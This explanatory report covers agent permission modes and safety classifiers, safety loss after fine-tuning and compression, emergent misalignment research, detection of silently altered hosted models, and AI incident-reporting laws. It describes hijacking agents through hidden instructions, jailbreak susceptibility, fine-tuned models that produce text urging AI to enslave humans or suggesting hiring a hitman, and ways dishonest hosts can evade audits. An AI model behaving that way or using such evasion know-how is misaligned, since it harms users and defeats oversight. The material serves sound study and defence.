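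The main argument for auto mode is that it removes a reason to disable safeguards, much as a better-designed machine removes the incentive to bypass its guard. One Nuro engineer had begun building his own automatic approver because his colleagues hated the prompts, but he dropped it when auto mode arrived. If a quarter of sessions have no prompts and users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, they catch about 10% overall. A classifier that misses 17% would catch eight times as many.

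The argument is weaker for people who do read the prompts. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Auto mode also leaves the agent unsupervised for longer. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. In the August test, the classifier let through 11% of dangerous commands and people let through 86%. The benefit would therefore disappear if agents in auto mode attempted about eight times as many dangerous commands. That seems unlikely, but Anthropic has not published the number of attempts.

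Users also have to trust a system they can't easily inspect. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 papers and open-source systems, criticises commercial agents for offering AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, with little transparency or accountability. In one of the outside tests Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs found that none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the classifier, so the test could show little about whether the classifier helps.

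The model behind the classifier also changes. It was Sonnet 4.6 in March, and the November documentation lists Sonnet 5 as the default. The 17% miss rate therefore applies only to an older version.

YoloFS reduces prompts by holding the agent's file changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It interrupts only when the agent tries to reach something sensitive, such as a password file. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. Nobody has to predict what a command will do. YoloFS doesn't cover actions outside the file system, such as sending an email, and a tired user could still accept the final list of changes without reading it.

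### How an employer can fix the setting

An employer can limit which modes its developers use. Claude Code has *managed settings*, which an administrator controls for the whole organisation and which override a user's own. The employer can use them to set the starting mode or turn auto mode off. It can also block the no-prompts mode, according to Claude Code Playbook's *Permission Modes*, a third-party guide. Rules that forbid a particular command apply in every mode, and Anthropic describes how to require a person's approval before the agent publishes code.

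A reasonable policy might allow auto mode for ordinary development, require manual approval for live systems, and permit the no-prompts mode only on disposable machines that hold no passwords or customer data. Some of Anthropic's customers already work this way. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each action himself when he works on production infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

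Some teams will need exceptions. Suppose a team wants an agent to convert 4,000 files overnight with no prompts. The employer can approve this and record:

- who asked for the exception, who approved it and why;
- the project and machine it covers;
- the permission mode, and the versions of the agent and any classifier;
- the time at which the normal settings return.

The record should be kept with a log of the commands the agent ran. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited agent actions. If a database disappears overnight and there is no log, investigators may be unable to tell whether a person approved the command, a classifier allowed it or nobody checked it.

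Employers should also set the approval mode explicitly, even if they are happy with the current default, because the vendor may change it. A company might have told its customers or auditors that a person approves every command, and a new default can make that claim false without any employee having changed a setting.

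## Language models: what fine-tuning, editing and compression do to safety

Changing a language model's weights to fix one fault can unintentionally change other behaviour. In several experiments, models trained on harmless examples began to answer dangerous requests they had previously refused. Training on one narrow kind of bad example has also led to harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The damage ranges from almost nothing to severe, depending on the model, the data and the training method. Whoever changes the weights therefore has to test much more than the original fault.

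The people who changed Grok's prompts or switched off approval requests did not change the weights. Changing the weights takes more work, and there are three common ways to do it. *Fine-tuning* trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. *Model editing* changes selected weights directly, usually to correct one fact. *Quantisation* stores the weights at lower precision, which makes the model cheaper to run. An operator with a copy of the weights can do all three, and some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through an online service.

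### Why a narrow change can spread

A language model uses many of the same weights to answer a question about refunds, write code and refuse to explain how to make a weapon. Training that changes those weights to improve its answers about refunds can also affect the code it writes and the requests it refuses.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe fine-tuning as a search for the change in weights, Δθ, that makes this sum as small as possible:

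−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

- θ stands for the original weights, so θ + Δθ is the altered model.
- sᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ are the system prompt, the user's message and the desired answer in training example number *i*.
- p is the probability that the altered model gives that answer to that message.
- −log p is a penalty. It is zero if the model is certain to give the desired answer, and it grows as the probability falls.
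- Σ adds up the penalties for all the training examples.

If training raises the probability of a desired answer from 10% to 80%, the penalty for that example falls from 2.3 to 0.22 (with natural logarithms). But the total penalty covers only the training examples. Suppose a company trains a model on 600 answers about product returns, and this also lowers the share of dangerous requests the model refuses from 99% to 80%. The total penalty doesn't include that drop, so training can still finish with an excellent score.

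### Safety loss after harmless training

Qi and colleagues measured this loss in two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained one copy of each model on Alpaca and another on Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, making a single pass through each collection. Before and after training, they gave the models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received the worst rating.

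| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The models kept their ordinary abilities, so customers might not have noticed anything wrong. Refusals weakened more for fraud, malware, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, so a short test that left those out would have understated the damage.

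Both models are now old, but newer experiments have found the same problem. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused nearly all harmful requests and trained them on just 100 ordinary examples. Afterwards the models gave unsafe answers to as many as 85.7% of harmful requests, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The 85.7% is the worst result across several models and datasets, not what a typical operator should expect.

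The altered models still seem to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *DataShield* (2026), a study of how to filter training data, found that they did so internally but complied more readily. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples. The damage is therefore easier to repair than lost knowledge would be, but someone has to test for it.

### Emergent misalignment

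In February 2025, researchers reported that a model trained to do one narrow thing badly also gave harmful answers to everyday questions on other subjects. They called this side effect *emergent misalignment*. The work later appeared in Nature as Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help and the answer contained code with an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. But it also produced text claiming that AI should enslave humans, and when a user was fed up with their husband, similar models generated advice to consider hiring a hitman.

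On eight selected questions, a second model, grading answers for harm, judged 20% of the trained GPT-4o's answers misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. After training, the rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and lower for the weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team picked the eight questions because they produced interesting behaviour, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

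Three comparisons helped to narrow down the cause:

- Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so coding practice alone was not responsible.
- Models trained on the same insecure code did not show similar behaviour if the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but did not give the same harmful answers to innocent questions.

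The second comparison suggests that the apparent intent behind the training examples matters as well as their content. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals could miss emergent misalignment. The damage that Qi and colleagues found could also go undetected if a test used only everyday questions.

A company could accidentally train its model on bad advice, for example by using old support tickets that contain it. Betley and colleagues describe follow-up work in which models trained on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Reading the data may not reveal the problem. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model wrote lists of numbers, and researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining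 numbers could still make another model misaligned, which is a reason to be careful with training examples that another model wrote.

### How often it happens

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download. They trained each model twice on insecure code and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion weights, became clearly more misaligned both times, and three more did so once.

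*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test with eight open models and 13 training datasets. The test measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001. The near-zero result may not mean that Qwen3.8-27B is especially sturdy, because its design is unusual and the training method reached only part of the model.

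Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and misalignment, and their worst result came from one of the smaller models. The training data may explain some of the difference. Insecure code did not consistently misalign any of Schreiber and Goldstein's smaller models, but Domingues and colleagues also used other datasets, several of which did much more damage.

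They also found that one overall score can miss changes in specific behaviours. On average across their eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight original questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on their scale. Two altered models with identical scores on the original questions still typically differed by 0.28 on at least one kind of behaviour. Each result comes from a single training run, and language models did the grading, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

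### Explanations and countermeasures

A leading explanation is that a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, and that narrow training on bad answers then strengthens a malicious one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues for a version of this. The explanation also fits a finding in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards. The evidence is not settled. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that one proposed internal sign of the change, a sudden turn in the direction of the weight updates, did not consistently coincide with bad behaviour.

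Rao and colleagues also warn that an apparent repair can be misleading. Their misaligned model seemed to recover after only about 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared.

Other countermeasures can leave the problem in place even when the model passes the standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the usual questions. The rate was 25% when the system prompt asked for answers in a format resembling the training code. With that kind of prompt, it was still 22.3% when insecure code made up only a fifth of the mixture.

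The same thing happened when the researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the poisonous ones, 20% of the total, were all for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A model trained on insecure code also still showed some misalignment in response to coding prompts after further training on as many as 10,000 good conversations. These methods reduce the harm, but finding no misalignment on general questions is weak evidence that there is none on questions that resemble the training data.

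Researchers disagree about whether stopping the training early would help. Betley and colleagues doubted it because coding skill and misalignment developed too closely together in the model they tracked. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies during training and looked for the last one that was not measurably worse than a counterpart trained on secure code. In the seven training runs that had produced misalignment, that copy had learned 93% of the task on average and never less than 75%. Early stopping therefore seems worth trying, but whether a copy appears worse depends on the test. Under hostile prompts, one of Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped models behaved about as badly as the fully trained version.

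### Editing a single fact

Model editing can correct one fact, such as the city of a company's head office, by changing a small part of a model's weights. It looks safer than fine-tuning because its target is so narrow, but *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found that some single edits with a method called ROME made each of three language models collapse.

A model counted as collapsed if its *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, exceeded 1,000. At that level, the model is on average as unsure of the next word or part of a word as if it were choosing at random from 1,000 options. Further tests confirmed severe damage. In most of the harmful edits, the subject was a single common word at the start of the prompt. Other edits from the same collection left the models working normally.

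This experiment shows that a small change to the weights can have a very large effect. An operator who made 50 successful edits could still ruin the model with the 51st, so they would need to test its general ability after every edit. The experiment covers old models and mainly one editing method, so it doesn't show that editing is usually dangerous.

### Compressing a model

An operator may quantise a model to save money, without meaning to change its behaviour. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits. Each weight changes slightly, because 4 bits can represent only 16 values.

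Compression does not affect safety in a consistent direction. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports that earlier audits found refusals changed in different directions depending on the model and the method. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which proposes a way to compare how models recognise danger, reports that compression can weaken or strengthen refusals, and that moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserves or improves a model's trustworthiness. There are also null results, including one study in which the internal signal linked to refusals survived compression to 8 bits.

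A model's average accuracy can stay the same even when its individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and after compression 40 correct answers become wrong and 40 wrong ones become right. Accuracy is still 90%, but 80 answers have changed, and the 40 new mistakes may be more dangerous than the 40 that were corrected.

Some of those changes may not come from compression, because a chatbot's answers also vary from one run to the next. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* therefore compares 4-bit quantisation with other disturbances of the same size. An operator can more simply run the original model twice. If 60 answers differ between those two runs, 80 differences after compression are much less alarming than they first appear.

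### A support model with one recurring error

Suppose an electronics retailer's support chatbot keeps wrongly telling customers they can return opened headphones. Staff write 600 correct replies and fine-tune the model on them. The side effects of fine-tuning are the same whether the change is unofficial or approved, but only the approval process is likely to find them.

Rerunning old tests after a change, to check that nothing else has broken, is called *regression testing*. The retailer runs the old and new versions on the same 1,300 questions, with these invented results:

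| Test | Questions | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error: returns of opened headphones | 200 | 120 | 0 |
| Unrelated tasks: deliveries, repairs, invoices | 500 | 40 | 45 |
| Refusals: requests for other customers' addresses, help with fraud | 300 | 6 | 48 |
| Rare, high-harm cases: swollen batteries, smoke, burns | 300 | 0 | 6 |

If the retailer tested only for the headphone error, it would see no failures in 200 questions and release the model. It would be right that the error is now rare, with a rate below about 1.5% at 95% confidence. But the chatbot would now comply with 16% of the requests it should refuse, up from 2%, and would sometimes give dangerous advice about a swollen battery.

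An overall score would be just as misleading, because total failures fall from 166 to 99 and the damaged model looks better than the original. The retailer needs a separate limit for each row, and should set those limits before it sees the results, because people may be tempted to excuse a bad result afterwards.

The battery test also needs many questions. If the new model fails on 2% of such questions, a 20-question test has about a two-thirds chance of finding no failures.

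The experiments above suggest a few more tests:

- **Open-ended everyday questions.** Emergent misalignment can appear in these even when refusals still work.
- **Questions that resemble the training data.** The retailer could ask for general advice in the middle of a conversation about headphones, using the live system prompt.
- **Harmless requests that sound dangerous.** "How do I kill a frozen app?" checks whether the model now refuses too much.
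- **The version that customers will use.** If the retailer compresses the model after fine-tuning it, it should test the compressed copy.

The retailer should keep the old weights and add the new version, its training data and its test results to the configuration record. It can then restore the old version quickly if customers find a fault the tests missed.

### The case for local fine-tuning

Refusing to adapt the model also has a downside. Suppose the chatbot has 50,000 conversations a month, 1,000 of them about opened headphones and 100 about overheating or swollen batteries. At the rates in the table, the old model misinforms 600 customers a month about returns. The new one misinforms almost none, but gives about two customers dangerous advice about a battery. The retailer should not release that version, but it has a good reason to try again. It can't expect the provider to do the work,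 because the provider has no reason to teach a general model one shop's returns policy.

A second attempt could well succeed. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on good answers to the same prompts they had used for most of their misaligned models, and the eight bad behaviours barely increased. That seems to conflict with the large losses that Guo and colleagues found after harmless training. The training method may explain part of the difference. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Guo and colleagues also found that LoRA reduced the early damage, although it protected less as the training data grew.

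Adding safety examples to the training data helps only partly. When Qi and colleagues added 250 of them to Alpaca, the share of worst-rated answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. Stronger protection may be possible. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports that a method that adjusts its constraints during training kept unsafe answers close to their original level in five models, even though the training data was harmful. But such a method might also make it harder for a model to learn a useful correction.

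The retailer might also be able to correct the headphone error without changing the weights, by adding a line to the system prompt. Staff could remove that line in seconds, although the Grok incidents show that prompt changes need testing too. Fine-tuning makes more sense if the error persists despite clear instructions.

Many operators don't have a good set of harmful requests to test a model with, or staff who know how to judge the answers. A provider that offers fine-tuning as a service can test every customer's model and withhold any that fail. An operator that has downloaded the weights has to run the tests itself. Qi and colleagues suggest that licences for open models could require a safety test before anyone releases an altered version, but acknowledge that such terms are hard to enforce.

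## Open models run by other companies: detecting an altered copy

A company that rents access to an open language model usually can't inspect the copy it is using, but it can compare the copy's answers with those of the original model. Researchers who did this in 2024 found that the answers from 11 of 31 commercial services differed from those produced by the published weights. Such a comparison can miss small changes, and it doesn't show whether a change was deliberate or a mistake in the set-up.

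### How a hosted copy can change

A developer such as Meta publishes a model's weights. A hosting company downloads them, runs the model on its own processors and charges for each request. The electronics retailer in the previous section might rent the model for its support chatbot this way. It would send its customers' questions to the host and receive only text in return.

The host can save money by compressing the model. The 70-billion-weight model in the previous section needs at least two 80-gigabyte processors at full size, but only one at 4 bits per weight. If the price stays the same, the host keeps the saving, while the retailer bears the risk that the compressed copy refuses fewer dangerous requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds that a busy host may also send requests to a different version of the model to spread the load.

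Open licences generally let a host compress a model, so compression isn't tampering by itself. It becomes tampering if the host has promised customers the original. A host can avoid the problem by disclosing the change, and such disclosure seems to have become more common. Of nine hosts that researchers tested in 2024, only two disclosed changes that could affect answers. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sampled 37 *endpoints*, each of which is one model as offered by one company. The host stated the precision of the weights for 27 of them, including eight that used 4 bits.

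Some customers buy through a reseller, which adds another company that could alter the model. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial resellers and found silent model substitutions, conversations that lost earlier information, and charges that didn't match the published prices. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a seller that charged the official GPT-5 price for answers that matched the statistical profile of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model.

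To a customer, a faulty set-up can look much like an altered model. The host may use the wrong temperature, a setting that controls how much the answers vary. It may have an outdated chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the text the model receives. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, tells users of two Kimi models to get copies with corrected templates. The host may also have downloaded a compressed file that never worked, a problem that *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines in public collections of models. In each case the retailer gets worse answers even though nobody meant to change the model.

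### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that needs only text. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, several times each because answers vary. The test then measures how far apart the two sets of answers are, using a quantity called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

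MMD = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2E[k(r, s)]

- r and r′ are two answers from the reference copy to the same prompt.
- s and s′ are two answers from the service to that prompt.
- k is the similarity of two answers. Gao and colleagues compare them position by position and count the matches, which can be expressed as a share of all positions.
- E is the average over all such pairs and all prompts.

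Suppose two reference answers match at 40% of positions on average, two service answers at 44%, and a reference answer and a service answer at only 36%. The distance is 0.40 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.36 = 0.12. If the service ran the reference model in the same way, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

The distance would rarely be exactly zero, even between two samples from the same model. To find out whether 0.12 could be chance, the customer can pool all the answers, keeping each with its prompt, and randomly relabel them "reference" or "service", so that the two new sets differ only by chance. If only eight of 1,000 such shuffles give a distance of 0.12 or more, a gap that large would arise by chance about 0.8% of the time. Gao and colleagues mostly estimated the distances chance would produce by drawing new samples from the reference model instead, but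 shuffling gave similar results.

The researchers tried the test on models they had altered by compression or by watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test's median *power*, the probability of detecting a real change, was 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

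It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is further evidence that narrow training affects unrelated answers.

### The 2024 audit

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints from nine companies, covering four of Meta's Llama models. They required stronger evidence of a difference than in the trials. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's weights in at least five of ten repeated tests, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Each test cost less than a dollar.

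Eleven endpoints failed, including all four from Perplexity, three from Amazon Bedrock and two from Groq. Some differences were large. On one set of prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. The audit didn't establish what caused the differences.

Passing the test was not proof of an unaltered copy either. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, though the company disclosed that it used quantisation. (Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Together AI. The paper says he did the work at Stanford and that no host saw the results before publication.)

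These results are now too old to guide a choice of host, and nobody seems to have published an equally broad audit of current services against reference weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) covers only four endpoints and found clear differences in two, both serving a small Llama model. A third, run by Hugging Face, failed the MMD test every time because it left out a space at the start of each answer. The difference largely disappeared once the researchers restored the space.

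Mei and colleagues' study covers 37 current endpoints, but it doesn't measure how many hosts cheat. They assumed that the hosts of 26 endpoints were honest and used those endpoints to check their test for false alarms. The test rarely flagged any of the 26, which is mildly reassuring about those endpoints because it would often have flagged a host that sent a tenth of requests to a cheaper model.

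### How often a flagged service is really altered

The retailer might run a test on its host and get a positive result. The chance that the host has really altered the model depends on how common alteration is, as well as on the quality of the test. Suppose customers test 2,000 services with 77% power and 5% false alarms:

| | 35% are altered | 5% are altered |
|---|---|---|
| Altered services | 700 | 100 |
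| Altered and flagged | 539 | 77 |
| Unaltered but flagged | 65 | 95 |
| Share of flagged services that are altered | 89% | 45% |

The 35% is close to the share of endpoints that failed the test in 2024, but the test may have flagged some unaltered endpoints or missed some altered ones. If hosts have become more careful since then, an endpoint flagged now is less likely to have been altered than one flagged in 2024.

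If 5% of services are altered, the probability that the retailer's host is altered rises from 45% after one failed test to about 93% after it fails a second, independent test. However, repeating the test only protects against false flags caused by chance. A missing space or a wrong temperature would produce a flag every time, so the retailer still has to ask the host for an explanation.

### Moonshot AI's checks on its Kimi models

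A developer knows more than a customer about how its model should behave. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, received complaints that Kimi K2 made mistakes with tools when other companies hosted it. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* therefore sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service.

The first measure is how often a host's copy of the model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service. If each calls a tool on 2,000 requests, and 1,500 of those requests are the same, the score is 75%. The second measure is the share of tool calls in the correct format.

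In November 2025, two of the 11 outside companies hosting Kimi K2 Thinking scored below Moonshot's threshold of 73% on the first measure. One, NovitaAI, missed by less than a point, and Moonshot's own service averaged only 76% in the company's repeated tests. Nebius's result for an earlier Kimi model is harder to attribute to chance, because it scored 50.6% against a threshold of 80% and called tools about half as often as Moonshot's service did.

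The format scores point towards faulty set-ups. For the earlier model, four companies had 72% to 73% of tool calls in the correct format. vLLM and SGLang, two free programs that hosts commonly use to run models, had similar scores in the same test, at 76% and 73%. The four companies may have installed standard software without the extra step that Moonshot recommends to force the correct format.

Another difference came from Moonshot's own service, which renames the labels on earlier tool calls before the model reads them. A host that ran the original weights without this step could get more errors. Moonshot now advises hosts to add the renaming step.

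Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that misused settings, such as temperature, also explained many of the poor benchmark scores that users had complained about. It describes a broader set of six checks, including long mathematics problems that can expose compression damage that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, which is far more computing than most customers would pay for. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do.

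Moonshot competes with these hosts because it also sells access to Kimi. It has published its testing program and half of the test requests, so a host that disputes its score can repeat much of the test.

### What a dishonest host can hide

Moonshot's checks mainly help hosts that want to run the model correctly. Cai and colleagues considered hosts that want to avoid detection, and found weaknesses in every method that relies on text alone:

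- **Asking the model what it is.** Models usually gave the name of their family and developer but not their size or precision. A hidden system prompt could also make them claim to be a different model.
- **Recognising the style.** Programs trained to tell a compressed model's answers from the original's were right about half the time, no better than guessing.
- **Running benchmarks.** An 8-bit version of Qwen2-72B scored 86.85% on a mathematics test, and the original scored 86.83%. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the original model.
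- **Measuring the distance between answers.** When a host sent only 20% of requests to an 8-bit copy, the MMD test did no better than chance.

The rank-based study also found that none of its tests detected 8-bit copies of two models. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), whether a test can detect a 4-bit copy depends on the model and the prompts. The 77% in the base-rate example is therefore too optimistic for some changes.

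Cai and colleagues got better results from *log-probabilities*, which show how likely each word or part of a word was according to the model. These change even when the model is compressed. However, the host has to supply them, and the customer has to be able to run a reference copy. They also vary slightly with the hardware and software.

Adjusting a test to tolerate differences between honest hosts can make it worse at detecting dishonest ones. Mei and colleagues adjusted the MMD test to allow for the different temperatures, system prompts and other settings that honest hosts use. The adjusted test had no power to detect a host that sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model.

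Their own method first adjusts for such differences across the whole set of answers, then counts individual answers that still look unusual for the claimed model. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, it almost never detected the substitution.

In 79% of tests with short answers, the method also flagged a host that openly added its own system prompt. It flagged openly compressed 4-bit copies in no more than about 1% of such tests. A customer who treated every flag as cheating would accuse the host that added a prompt and trust the one that compressed the model, though both had disclosed their changes.

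### Signatures, hardware checks and customer tests

A customer who wants stronger evidence needs help from the developer or the host. The table compares the tests that customers can run alone with two methods that require this help.

| Method | What it can prove | What it misses | Whom the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model file | The file is the one the signer released | Which file the host actually runs | The signer, and the host's word that it uses that file |
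| Hardware attestation | A machine loaded particular weights and software | Faults in that software, and requests sent to other machines | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever published the expected values |
| Customer-run test | The answers differ by more than chance would explain | Small or occasional changes, and the cause of a difference | The source of the reference answers |

A signature begins with a *hash*, a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing a single weight changes the hash. The developer signs the hash, and anyone who downloads the file can recalculate it and check the signature. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) introduced free software for this, from a project that involved Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that signers can also use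 a public log, so that others can check when somebody signed a model.

Signing protects the host against a corrupted or malicious download. It does much less for the retailer, which never receives the file. A host could check the signature on the original and then run a compressed copy. A valid signature shows only that the file is the one the signer released, not that the model is safe or works.

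*Hardware attestation* can close part of this gap. The host runs the model inside a protected area of the processor, which calculates hashes of the weights and software it has loaded. The processor signs these hashes with a key that its manufacturer controls, and the customer compares them with those the developer published. When Cai and colleagues tested this with a small model on one processor, the protection reduced output by about 3% under heavy use and delayed the start of each answer by 11 milliseconds. Larger models that run across many processors might slow down more.

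Cost is therefore probably not the main obstacle. Hosts have to offer attestation, and somebody has to publish hashes for the weights and the software. If the host keeps its software secret, the customer learns only that the machine is running an unknown program. The customer's connection must also lead to the attested machine. Otherwise, the host could show one machine to inspectors and use another for ordinary requests.

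Mathematical proofs could avoid the need to trust a chip manufacturer, but producing one for every answer would take a lot of computation. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a small share of requests instead, and reports that this reduces output by less than 1%. Spot checks can be good at detecting frequent cheating. If a host alters 10% of answers and cannot predict which ones the customer will check, 50 random checks have a 99.5% chance of including at least one altered answer.

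### Why unchanged weights are not enough

Proof that the host uses the original weights would still leave much of the system unchecked. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested five open models on six programs that run such models. They kept the weights, prompts, settings and processor the same and turned off random variation in the answers. One model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference program and 61.9% on another, Ollama.

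That was the largest gap, and most were a few percentage points or less. But the choice of program also changed the same model's vulnerability to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, by 8.9 points. Pape and colleagues traced the differences to the programs' default settings and to small rounding errors. Rounding can change a word early in an answer, which can then change everything after it.

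The host also controls parts of the system outside the model. It can add a system prompt, remove a filter or cut off the start of a long conversation without changing the weights, which would still match the developer's hash. If the retailer's instructions about swollen batteries come at the start of the conversation, a host that silently drops the oldest text could remove them.

The retailer should therefore ask the host for the hash and precision of the weights, the name and version of the software, the chat template, any added system prompt, the default settings and the maximum length of a conversation, and keep these with the model's name in its configuration record. Its contract with the host can require notice before any of these change.

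The retailer can also save answers from the day it approves the service and compare new answers with them every week. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that a test with 250 very short questions costs less than five cents, although the test can't identify the cause of a difference. If a comparison shows a change, the retailer should rerun its own tests of refusals and battery advice before it argues with the host about the cause. Those tests show whether its customers are in danger, and the retailer can switch to another host or turn the chatbot off while it waits for the host's reply.

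## Frontier AI developers: reporting and withdrawing faulty models

Developers of the most capable AI models must report some serious failures to the authorities in California and the European Union, and New York will require the same from 1 January 2027. The two state laws mostly apply only after severe harm. In late November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the think tank CEPA, that no AI agent's escape from a test had clearly met the state laws' threshold. A developer can withdraw a faulty model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies of a model once it has published the weights.

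Rules requiring AI developers to report incidents are recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reports compulsory for general-purpose AI. California's governor signed SB 53 that September. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has a similar law, which, like New York's, starts in 2027. No US federal law clearly requires incident reports, according to Fischer and Presta.

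### Who must report, and when

These laws refer to a model's provider as its developer. They identify the largest models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Article 55 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
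| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay" |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline |
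| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

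- Somebody accesses, modifies or copies out a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
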